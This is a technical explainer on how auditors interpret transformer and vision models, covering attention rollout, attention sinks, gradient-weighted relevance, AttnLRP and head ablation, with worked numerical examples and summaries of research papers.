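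Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, tested Grad-CAM and CRAFT on the same 90 models. They trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny on three sets of 80 ImageNet classes and saved each model at ten stages of training, with accuracies from about 10 to 80 per cent. Their abstract reports that explanations of the two newer architectures become more faithful and less sensitive to small changes in the image as training progresses. In the detailed results, however, Grad-CAM's faithfulness, measured as the correlation between its scores and the effect of removing features, had no consistent trend with accuracy in any architecture. The gains in faithfulness came from CRAFT, on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, in tests that removed its most important concepts. They did not run those tests on Grad-CAM, so the results do not establish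 that CRAFT is more faithful than Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM heatmaps became more sensitive to small changes in the image as accuracy rose. The increase was strong for VGG16 and ResNet50, but slight and late in training for ConvNeXt-Tiny. VGG16 had the highest sensitivity, possibly because its channel weights depend on the image, while ResNet50's channel weights at the last layer are fixed after training. CRAFT's maps were much steadier, which Göller and colleagues attribute to the method's heavy smoothing. VGG16 also had the most compact Grad-CAM heatmaps, and they became more compact with training. The study found no matching gain in faithfulness, so an auditor could be wrong to read compact heatmaps as a sign that the model concentrates on the object.

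*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared Grad-CAM and four other attribution methods across models of different sizes, including transformers, and found that localisation-based explanation quality did not consistently improve with size. An audit of a small model therefore has to be repeated when a larger version replaces it, because the new heatmaps may be no more trustworthy.

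## Attention rollout in transformers

In a standard vision transformer, one attention layer can carry information from any patch to any other, whereas the position of a cell in a convolutional network limits where its evidence can come from. After a few layers, the transformer's vector at one patch's position may hold information from the whole image. Attention rollout uses only the attention weights to estimate where that information came from.

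### How an attention head works

Let the rows of a matrix X be the token vectors. Each head multiplies X by three trained matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, which the head uses to average the values:

Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV

The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, which each have d entries. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the number of entries. The softmax then turns each row of scores into weights. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Row i of A holds the weights for token i, and row i of O holds the resulting weighted average.

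Each head then multiplies its result by an output matrix. With the residual connection, and leaving normalisation aside, the attention block computes

X′ = X + Σₕ Aₕ X Wₕ

where Wₕ is the product of head h's value and output matrices.

### From attention weights to rollout

The attention weights in the last layer are a poor guide to the input because they show how much the class token takes from each position, and by then the vector at each position is a mixture of many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, saw this in a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the missing verb of a sentence was singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". Above the third layer, the attention weights were almost uniform and had no readable pattern.

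Their solution was to trace the weights back to the input through a simplified model. It averages the heads into one matrix A and ignores the matrices Wₕ, so the attention block becomes X + AX, or (I + A)X, where I is the identity matrix. The rows of I + A add up to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it:

Â = ½I + ½A

Rollout is the product of these matrices over all L layers:

R = Â_L · Â_(L−1) · … · Â₁

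Entry (i, j) of R estimates the share of token i's final vector that comes from input token j. To get a heatmap, the auditor takes the class token's row, drops the entry for the class token itself and arranges the rest as a grid of patches. A language model that predicts the next word has no class token, so the auditor uses the row of the token from which the model makes that prediction. Rollout needs extra steps for Swin because its attention matrices change size between stages.

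Suppose a model has two tokens and each attends equally to both. Every entry of A is 0.5, and each layer's mixed matrix is [[0.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.75]]. Over two layers, information from token 2 can reach token 1 by crossing in either the first layer or the second. The matrix product adds both paths, 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25, so rollout attributes 0.375 of token 1's final representation to token 2 and the remaining 0.625 to token 1 itself.

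Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. It computes the most that could flow from the output token to a given input token without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe share its capacity. In the two-layer example, each of the two paths to token 2 can carry 0.25, so the flow is 0.5. The flow to token 1 is 1.0. The two values do not add up to one because the algorithm computes each flow separately.

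Attention flow takes far more computation than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation for n tokens and L layers grows with L²n⁴ for attention flow and Ln² for rollout. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, a common size for image models, those terms are about 217 billion and 466,000.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow by replacing one word at a time with an unknown-word marker and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The first model was small and predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, which usually depends on one word. In its last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage over raw weights almost disappeared on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews,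 where the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout's heatmap does not depend on the class the auditor wants to explain. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same heatmap for "cat", "dog" and every other label. Randomizing the weights of the final classification layer would not change the heatmap either, because rollout never uses that layer. Rollout therefore cannot show an auditor why a model chose "melanoma" over "harmless mole".

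Attention weights are never negative, so in attention rollout, evidence for a class and evidence against it both add to a token's score, even where their effects on the output cancel. Averaging the heads loses more information, because it gives a head that matters a great deal the same weight as one that could be removed without effect.

Attention rollout leaves out the value and output matrices, so it measures how strongly one token attends to another but not what information passes between them. If a head's matrices map a token's vector to zero, that token adds nothing to the head's output, but rollout still counts its attention weight in full.

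Normalisation can make rollout's equal mix of I and A misstate how much attention contributes. In many language models, an attention block works on a rescaled copy of the token vectors and adds its result to the unscaled originals. If an original vector has length 10 and the update has length 1, the vector hardly changes, but rollout still attributes half of the new vector to the attention step.

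The feed-forward network cannot move information between tokens, but it can amplify, erase or reverse what a token already holds. Rollout ignores these changes. If attention brings the word "not" to the class token and the feed-forward network then removes it, rollout still gives "not" credit. This omission may be serious. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) cites earlier experiments in which transformers performed surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns that did not depend on the input. In such a model, most of the useful computation has to happen in the parts that rollout ignores.

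### Why the rows of rollout become alike

Rollout has another weakness, which comes from multiplying the matrices. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed it in July 2026 with a tool from the theory of Markov chains. The Dobrushin coefficient of a matrix P whose rows each add up to one is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

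κ(P) = ½ · max over i, k of Σⱼ |Pᵢⱼ − Pₖⱼ|

The coefficient κ(R) is 0 if all rows of a rollout matrix R are identical and 1 if some pair of rows has no overlap. Let v be the average of R's n rows. By the theorem, the largest total difference between v and any row of R is at least κ(R) and at most 2κ(R)(n − 1)/n. A small coefficient therefore means that all rows are nearly the same.

In the example with two tokens that attend evenly, the coefficient halves with each layer:

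| Layers | First row of rollout | Second row of rollout | Dobrushin coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.750 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.563, 0.438 | 0.438, 0.563 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.531, 0.469 | 0.469, 0.531 | 0.0625 |

After four layers, the auditor gets nearly the same result from any token's row. Attention flow does no better, since it gives both input tokens a value of 1.0 at that depth.

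For real attention matrices, Biccari and colleagues prove an upper limit:

κ(R) ≤ the product over all layers of (1 + κ(A)) / 2

Every factor is below one, but the factors can approach one in later layers, so the limit does not guarantee that the coefficient shrinks to zero. The coefficient did shrink quickly in transformers trained to predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. It fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0000015 with twenty, while prediction accuracy stayed about the same.

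Much of this decline probably comes from how rollout is calculated. If all tokens in a layer attended identically, mixing attention equally with the identity matrix would halve the coefficient at every layer, and twenty halvings give 0.00000095, close to the measured value. The measurement also used a rollout matrix averaged over the whole test set, which can hide differences between rows in individual people's matrices.

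Similar rows did little harm in those models, which average all tokens before making a prediction. They would matter more in a vision transformer with a class token. If its rollout contracted as strongly, the class token's heatmap would be nearly identical to the one for a patch in the corner of the image, so it would show almost nothing specific about the prediction.

The common row can be uneven. The coefficient is 0 when every row of a matrix spreads its weight evenly, and also when every row puts all its weight on the first token. In the age models, the total difference between the common row and a uniform one was 0.13 to 0.16 after training, compared with about 0.018 for networks with random weights. Training had therefore changed which measurements received the most weight.

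Contraction alone is not evidence of learning, because an untrained network whose tokens attend almost evenly would also show it. An uneven common row is better evidence that training had an effect, but it does not show that the model relies on the highest-ranked measurements. Biccari and colleagues did not test that reliance by changing the measurements, and they describe rollout as a diagnostic of attention, not a faithful attribution. Across all 72 measurements, rollout's ranking barely correlated with a gradient-based ranking.

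### Attention sinks

In many transformers, a few tokens, called attention sinks, receive a very large share of the attention although they carry little content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) gives two typical examples: the token that marks the start of a text in language models and background patches in vision transformers.

One cause of attention sinks is the softmax, which forces the weights in each row to add up to one even when a head has nothing useful to collect. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the model sends the surplus to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes the result as almost no operation, since adding a very short vector leaves a token nearly unchanged. In some models, normalisation also helps sinks to form. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found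 that certain tokens in Llama 2 7B have a few extremely large entries. Normalisation rescales the vectors of these tokens, which shrinks all their other entries and makes the vectors nearly identical.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a content word whose value vector has length 2. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the content word contributes one of length 0.2. The content word contributes more than twice as much, but rollout gives the sink nine times as much credit.

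A sink can affect a head's output even when its value vector is short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared five open-weight models and found that the value vectors of sinks were short but pointed slightly away from those of other tokens. In *Contribution Weights* (2026), setting the sink's value vector to zero pushed the output of weakly active heads towards the directions of the content tokens, which suggests that the sink had been suppressing them. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that turning the heads' outputs towards the sink's value vector improved performance. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some sinks have long value vectors and can dominate a head's output. An auditor who finds a sink therefore has to look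 at its value vector, because the attention weight is the same in all these cases.

Attention sinks can make rollout almost useless for comparing inputs. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) plots rollout matrices for BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. In all six models, nearly all the weight was on a few unimportant tokens, and the plots for different texts looked much the same. This was a visual check on two texts, so it does not show how common the problem is.

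Liang and colleagues blame the long paths through the network. At each layer, information can pass through the attention step or skip it through the residual connection, so a model with 28 layers has 2²⁸ paths, or about 268 million. Only 28 of them use attention exactly once, while about 40 million use it 14 times. Rollout adds up all of these paths, so those with many attention steps dominate, and each step is another chance to end up at a sink. When they kept only the paths with one attention step, the sinks were much weaker and the two texts were easy to tell apart. Rollout still retained some information about the text, which a trained classifier could partly recover after the researchers removed the extreme values.

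In models that generate text, rollout is also biased toward early tokens. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. If the second token attends equally to both, rollout moves 0.25 of the second token's remaining share to the first token at each layer, and none of it returns. After 28 layers, rollout assigns 99.97 per cent of the second token's final vector to the first token, even though neither token is a sink. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to. They had tested rollout only on models without this restriction on attention.

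### Gradient-weighted relevance

Gradients can make a transformer's heatmap depend on the class, as they do in Grad-CAM. Applying Grad-CAM to the final token vectors does not work, because only the class token feeds the classifier and the gradient at every patch is therefore zero. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) uses the gradient of the attention weights instead.

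For a class with score y, a backward pass gives the gradient G = ∂y/∂A for every attention weight in every head. The method multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

Ā = average over heads of (G ⊙ A)⁺

It then starts with R = I and updates R layer by layer, from the input to the output:

R ← R + Ā · R

As in rollout, the class token's row of R gives the heatmap. The update is the same as multiplying R by I + Ā, so the method keeps rollout's structure and changes the weights.

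In the following example, a class token attends to a patch with a cat and a patch with a dog, and the gradients are for the class "dog".

| Patch | Head 1: weight, gradient | Head 2: weight, gradient | Average weight | Gradient-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8, −1 | 0.2, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.8, 2 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

The plain average does not distinguish between the patches. The gradient-weighted score picks out the dog, mostly because of head 2. Using the gradients for "cat" would give a different result.

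The gradient also partly corrects the problem with value vectors. Since a head's output is the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors, the gradient for the weight on token j is the dot product of j's value vector and the gradient at the head's output. A sink with a value vector near zero therefore gets a score near zero, however much attention it receives. The later layers also affect the score, because the gradient passes back through them.

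Some problems remain. Setting negative products to zero hides evidence against the class, just as the ReLU does in Grad-CAM. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an attention weight, not the effect of removing a patch. The method also passes scores between layers only through attention weights and residual connections.

Chefer and colleagues designed their 2021 method to cover encoder-decoder models and models that combine text and images. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that answer questions about images one word at a time. It computes gradients of the attention weights for each generated word, favours heads whose largest gradient for the image exceeds their largest gradient for the text, and gives little weight to words such as "the" that depend mainly on grammar.

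### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the whole network instead of following the attention weights alone. It starts with the class score as the total relevance and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, ideally without changing the total. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

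If two inputs contribute 6 and −1 to an output of 5, they receive relevance of 6 and −1, so evidence against the class stays visible. Software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Relevance passes through activation functions unchanged. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* had already combined a form of LRP with gradients, but it used the relevance only to weight the attention matrices, which it then multiplied together as in rollout.

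*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends LRP to the attention step, which is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For the product O = AV, the rule calculates how much each pair of weight and value contributes to the output, then splits that pair's relevance equally between the weight and the value. In the earlier example with the sink, suppose the sink's value is 0.1, the content word's value is 2, and the output's relevance equals the output, 0.29. The sink contributes 0.09, so its weight and value each get 0.045. The content word's weight and value each get 0.1.

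The relevance of the weights then has to pass back through the softmax to the scores Z from which the head computed them:

R(Zᵢⱼ) = Zᵢⱼ · ( R(Aᵢⱼ) − Aᵢⱼ · Σₖ R(Aᵢₖ) )

For the sink, the term in brackets is 0.045 − 0.9 × 0.145, or about −0.086, so if its score is positive, it gets negative relevance. This makes sense because a higher score would take attention away from the more useful word. The method then divides the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key and passes it back to the previous layer.

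These rules cover most of what rollout leaves out. The scores depend on the class, have a sign, and account for the values, output matrices, normalisation and feed-forward layers. The method adds little computation, because it can be run as a single backward pass with modified gradients, with the result multiplied by the input, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that AttnLRP was far better than rollout on Llama 3.1-8B at highlighting the answer to a question in a passage.

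*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) found that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore the positional encoding, which gives the model the order of the tokens. As a result, some relevance is lost on the way back to the input.

You et al. raise a more basic objection, that the equal split depends on how a programmer arranges the calculation. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the rule assigns the three numbers 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and setting any of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24. You et al. confirmed the effect in small attention networks without a softmax, where both orders of multiplication are possible. The softmax fixes the order in a standard transformer, so an auditor is unlikely to get different attributions from two versions of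 the same model for this reason, but the example shows that the equal split is partly a convention.

They also tested the softmax rule on BERT, a language model from 2018, with two sets of film reviews. An older version of LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. Its scores matched the effect of removing one word at a time better than AttnLRP's did, although AttnLRP had done better in earlier deletion and insertion tests. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers, but AttnLRP's rules could be more useful in the early ones.

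## What individual attention heads do, alone and together

Rollout averages the heads of each layer before it multiplies the layers, so two models with very different heads can get the same heatmap. Suppose a layer has two heads with the same value and output matrices. When a head gives a token its full attention, token a adds 4 to the class score and token b adds 2. In model A, head 1 attends only to a and head 2 only to b. In model B, both heads split their attention evenly between a and b.

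| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to a and b | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Class score | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Score without head 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score without head 2 | 4 | 3 |

Models A and B have identical rollouts and predictions. But if token a is a forbidden cue, such as a nationality in a credit application, an engineer could remove its influence by switching off a single head in model A but not in model B.

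Cross-head behaviour is anything a model does that depends on how its heads differ or interact. Heads are specialised when they do different jobs, as in model A, and redundant when several do the same job, as in model B. Composition occurs when a later-layer head uses information that an earlier head added to a token's vector. Compensation occurs when other parts of the model make up for a missing head. Average attention shows none of this, and changing it may have little effect. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the average attention to words such as "of" by 16 to 24 per cent and found no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and a small Llama model.

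### Removing heads

The simplest test, head ablation, sets a head's output to zero and measures how the model's performance changes. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tried it on an English-to-French translation model with 96 self-attention heads in the part that processes the English sentence. The full model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing one head at a time changed the score significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for four of those the score went up.

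The other 88 heads still matter, because the model needs most of its heads together even though most are dispensable one at a time. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those they estimated to be least important, they could remove about 20 per cent before translations became noticeably worse. The limit was about 40 per cent for BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond those points performance fell sharply. Some layers also need more heads than others. Most layers worked with one head instead of 16, but leaving only one in the last layer that connects the French output to the English input lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points.

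Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, examined what the important heads do in similar translation models. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90 per cent of the time. They called a head syntactic if it linked grammatically related words, such as verbs and their objects, clearly more often than a rule that always picks the most common distance between them. One head in the first layer mostly attended to rare words. In the model for film subtitles, it picked the rarest word in 66 per cent of the sentences that contained an uncommon word.

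They then multiplied the output of each head by a trainable gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. In an English-to-Russian model, this removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed.

Voita and colleagues could remove far more heads than Michel and colleagues, probably because the encoder kept training and the remaining heads could adapt. Their result shows how few heads the task requires, but it is weaker evidence of how many the original model used, which is what matters when auditing a deployed system.

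Setting a head's output to zero has the same problem as blacking out part of an image, because later layers may never have received such an input in training. Resample ablation instead inserts the output that the same head produced on unrelated text. This removes the head's information about the current text but keeps the vector realistic.

### Two heads that work only together

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) split each attention head into two parts that can be studied separately. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ of the query and key matrices, called the QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to. The product of the value and output matrices, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from those tokens.

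An earlier head can affect a later head's values, queries or keys. When it affects the values, information moves in two steps, and the combined attention pattern is the product of the two attention matrices. Rollout computes products of this kind, but it averages the heads. An earlier head that affects the queries or keys changes where the later head attends, and rollout has no term for this effect.

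Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, depend on this second kind of composition. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", an induction head helps the model predict "Sally".

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends to the token before it and adds to the vector of "Sally" the information that "Aunt" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Aunt" computes a query that matches the keys of tokens that follow "Aunt".
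3. The key at "Sally" contains that information, so "Sally" gets most of the attention.
4. The induction head copies "Sally" and raises its logit as the next token.

Without the previous-token head, the key would carry no information about "Aunt" and the match would fail.

If each layer had only the head described here, rollout would give the two "Aunt"s, "Sally" and the comma a share of 0.25 each. The comma plays no part in the prediction and gets its share only because the previous-token head at the second "Aunt" attends to it. Rollout credits the first "Aunt" as if the model had copied its content to the output, although that token only affected where the induction head attended.

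Gradients may not solve this. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the softmax is saturated and the gradient for the key is small. A gradient-based heatmap could therefore miss the first "Aunt".

Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks, where the induction heads continued random sequences of tokens that the model could not have learned in training. They later corrected a software error that had hidden some of the composition in that model. Two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to several recent tokens, so the four steps don't fully describe even this small model.

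In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward networks eliminated almost all of this improvement. A one-layer model has no earlier head to supply information about the previous token, and it normally lacks the sharp improvement that deeper models show early in training. To test the role of composition between heads, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, and one-layer models then showed this improvement too. For large models, they ran no ablations and had only correlational evidence.

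### How compensation hides a head's role

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared the effect of ablating a head with its direct effect, which is the amount that the head's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else in the model changed, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3:

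self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

An auditor who looked only at the ablation would credit this head with less than half of its direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda replaced the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of text and found such compensation for many heads in the later layers. The same happened in other model families.

Some of the compensation comes from other heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a task in which a model has to complete a sentence with the right name, and removed the three heads that normally copy that name. Some later heads, called backup heads, then started to attend to the name and raise its logit. Other later heads, which had already been lowering the logit, lowered it less. The backup heads contribute little in the intact model, so removing one alone would probably change little, and a tester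 could mistake it for an idle head.

Normalisation also compensates, although it has no heads or neurons that could respond to the loss. Before a language model computes its logits, it divides the final token vector by a factor S proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else larger. With S′ as the factor after ablation, and no other component responding,

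change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect was 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 per cent difference in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of the compensation. Normalisation is also a reason to avoid replacing a head's output with zeros. They examined the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. Zeroing the head's output shortened the final vector on all of these tokens, while resample ablation shortened it on about 91 per cent.

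A fixed correction factor would not repair the ablation scores, because the compensation varies widely between tokens. The compensation sometimes exceeds the head's whole contribution, so removing the head improves the prediction. Reporting the direct effect next to the ablation result helps, but the direct effect omits a head's influence through later parts of the model. It would be near zero for a previous-token head that acts only through an induction head. The auditor can also remove groups of heads, or hold the later parts of the model at their original outputs during the ablation to see how much they had compensated.

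### Why a head attends to a token

Ablation can show that a head matters but not why it attended to a particular token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, traced this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a token's vector as a sum of a few features. Many features have a readable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Because the attention score multiplies a vector at the query token by a vector at the key token, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

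score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(q) W_Q W_Kᵀ fⱼ(k)ᵀ + bias and error terms

Here fᵢ(q) is the part of the query token's vector that belongs to feature i, and the scaling by √d is left out.

In a text like the one about Aunt Sally, the heads that did the copying attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead. They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the others. They take this as a sign that the other heads had been compensating for the change.

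Another of their cases resembles the example of models A and B. The model answered yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Information from the token "banana" contributed to both answers, but through different heads. One group attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads moved attention from one group to the other and changed the answer from yes to no. Averaging over heads would mix the two groups, so rollout could highlight "banana" equally for both answers.

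A head may also attend to an unrelated token because of information that an earlier head wrote there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87 in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and had written features for Zambia into the vector of "a". The later head seems to link things that do not belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. In 185 test sentences that listed four cities from a country and one from elsewhere, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98 per cent of the time. A heatmap that highlighted "a" would have looked like noise, although the attention had a traceable cause.

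Kamath and colleagues' method explains the scores before the softmax. But a token can also receive a large weight because the other tokens scored low, and finding out why they did still takes manual inspection. Much circuit tracing doesn't address why a model attends where it does. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, treats the attention weights as constants, so it shows only what information moves. Other recent methods may make attention easier to explain. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, search for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into features without training an autoencoder.

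### Heads with several jobs, and jobs shared by several heads

Earlier research had studied how one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps track the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". These tasks account for most of what the head does, and switching it off to change one of them would probably affect the others. Even for this head, the feature analysis was incomplete. It suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

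Several heads can also share one function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them for any given input. In the attention layer studied most closely, no query or key piece lay entirely within one head. Removing a single query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces made almost no difference. Ablating only the head with the clearest previous-token pattern would have left much of this behaviour in place, because the other heads would still have attended to recent tokens.

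It is unclear how far this applies to the larger models that auditors usually examine. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention features are spread over several heads, but they wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real large language model. They were looking for a behaviour that can be understood only by viewing several heads together. This is a stricter standard than Bushnaq and colleagues' finding meets, because attention to the previous token is easy to recognise in one head. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes replacing a layer's heads with a larger number of simpler units that might be easier to interpret. But according to Luger and colleagues, methods of this type tend to split a single behaviour, such as copying by induction, across many units.

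### Access and labour

Rollout needs only the attention weights from one run. Head ablation requires changing activations during a run, which an interface that only returns text does not allow. It also takes one additional run per head for every input. That is manageable for BERT's 144 heads, but testing every pair would take 10,296 runs per input. Michel and colleagues estimate the importance of all heads at once from the gradient of the model's error with respect to a multiplier on each head. This measures the effect of weakening a head slightly, so it is better for choosing which heads to ablate than for replacing ablation.

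In return, the auditor gets testable claims about individual heads. An auditor can check the claim "This head attends to the city that does not belong" on new sentences, but a rollout heatmap provides no such claim about any particular head.

Feature tracing takes much more work. Kamath and colleagues needed a trained autoencoder at every layer, and people still had to interpret the features and design the follow-up experiments. Luger and colleagues released the code for their visual interface but not the software that computes the results it displays, so users have to build that software for their own model. The released code also doesn't let users type in new sentences or rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, both of which the team did to investigate the head in the Zambia example. Even with these functions, the team could explain only part of what that head does.

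## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Compared with feature tracing, displaying attention weights takes almost no work, because the model computes them anyway. Researchers often colour the words of a text by weight and treat the brightest words as the reasons for the prediction. This reading depends on four premises:

1. A token's attention weight measures how much the token contributes to the output of the attention layer.
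2. The tokens that contribute most to that output also have the most effect on the prediction.
3. The vector at a word's position still represents that word.
4. Clearly different weights would have led to a different prediction.

If all four are true, the words with the highest weights are the ones the model used. Much of the evidence comes from 2019 experiments on recurrent networks with a single attention layer, and only some of it applies to transformers.

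### Weight and contribution

The first premise can fail when value vectors differ in length. In the earlier example, the attention sink had nine times the weight of a content word but contributed less than half as much.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖α·f(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the head has applied its value and output matrices. The paper applied this measure to BERT's 144 attention heads, using 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22 per cent around its mean. If this variation were random, it would only moderately distort a ranking of tokens by attention weight alone.

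BERT's input contains separator tokens that mark where a passage ends, and attention heads often give them high weights. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for these tokens, so a high weight usually came with a short vector. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary words. Researchers had earlier concluded from the weights that BERT attends heavily to separators and punctuation, but these tokens contributed little when measured by length. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare words, a difference that the weights did not reflect.

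The premise therefore holds fairly well for ordinary words but badly for separators and punctuation. An auditor with access to the value vectors can correct for this. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the correction on a German-to-English translation system. People had marked which words correspond, and the vector lengths matched those marks better than the attention weights did.

The length of a token's weighted vector still doesn't account for its direction. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and their vectors are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), each contributes a vector of length 2.5, but the two contributions sum to zero. A long vector can also point in a direction that has no effect on the rest of the model.

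### From the attention layer to the prediction

Most of the models in the 2019 experiments used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word, called the hidden state. One attention layer then averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Because only that final layer follows the attention layer, these models should be a favourable case for the second premise.

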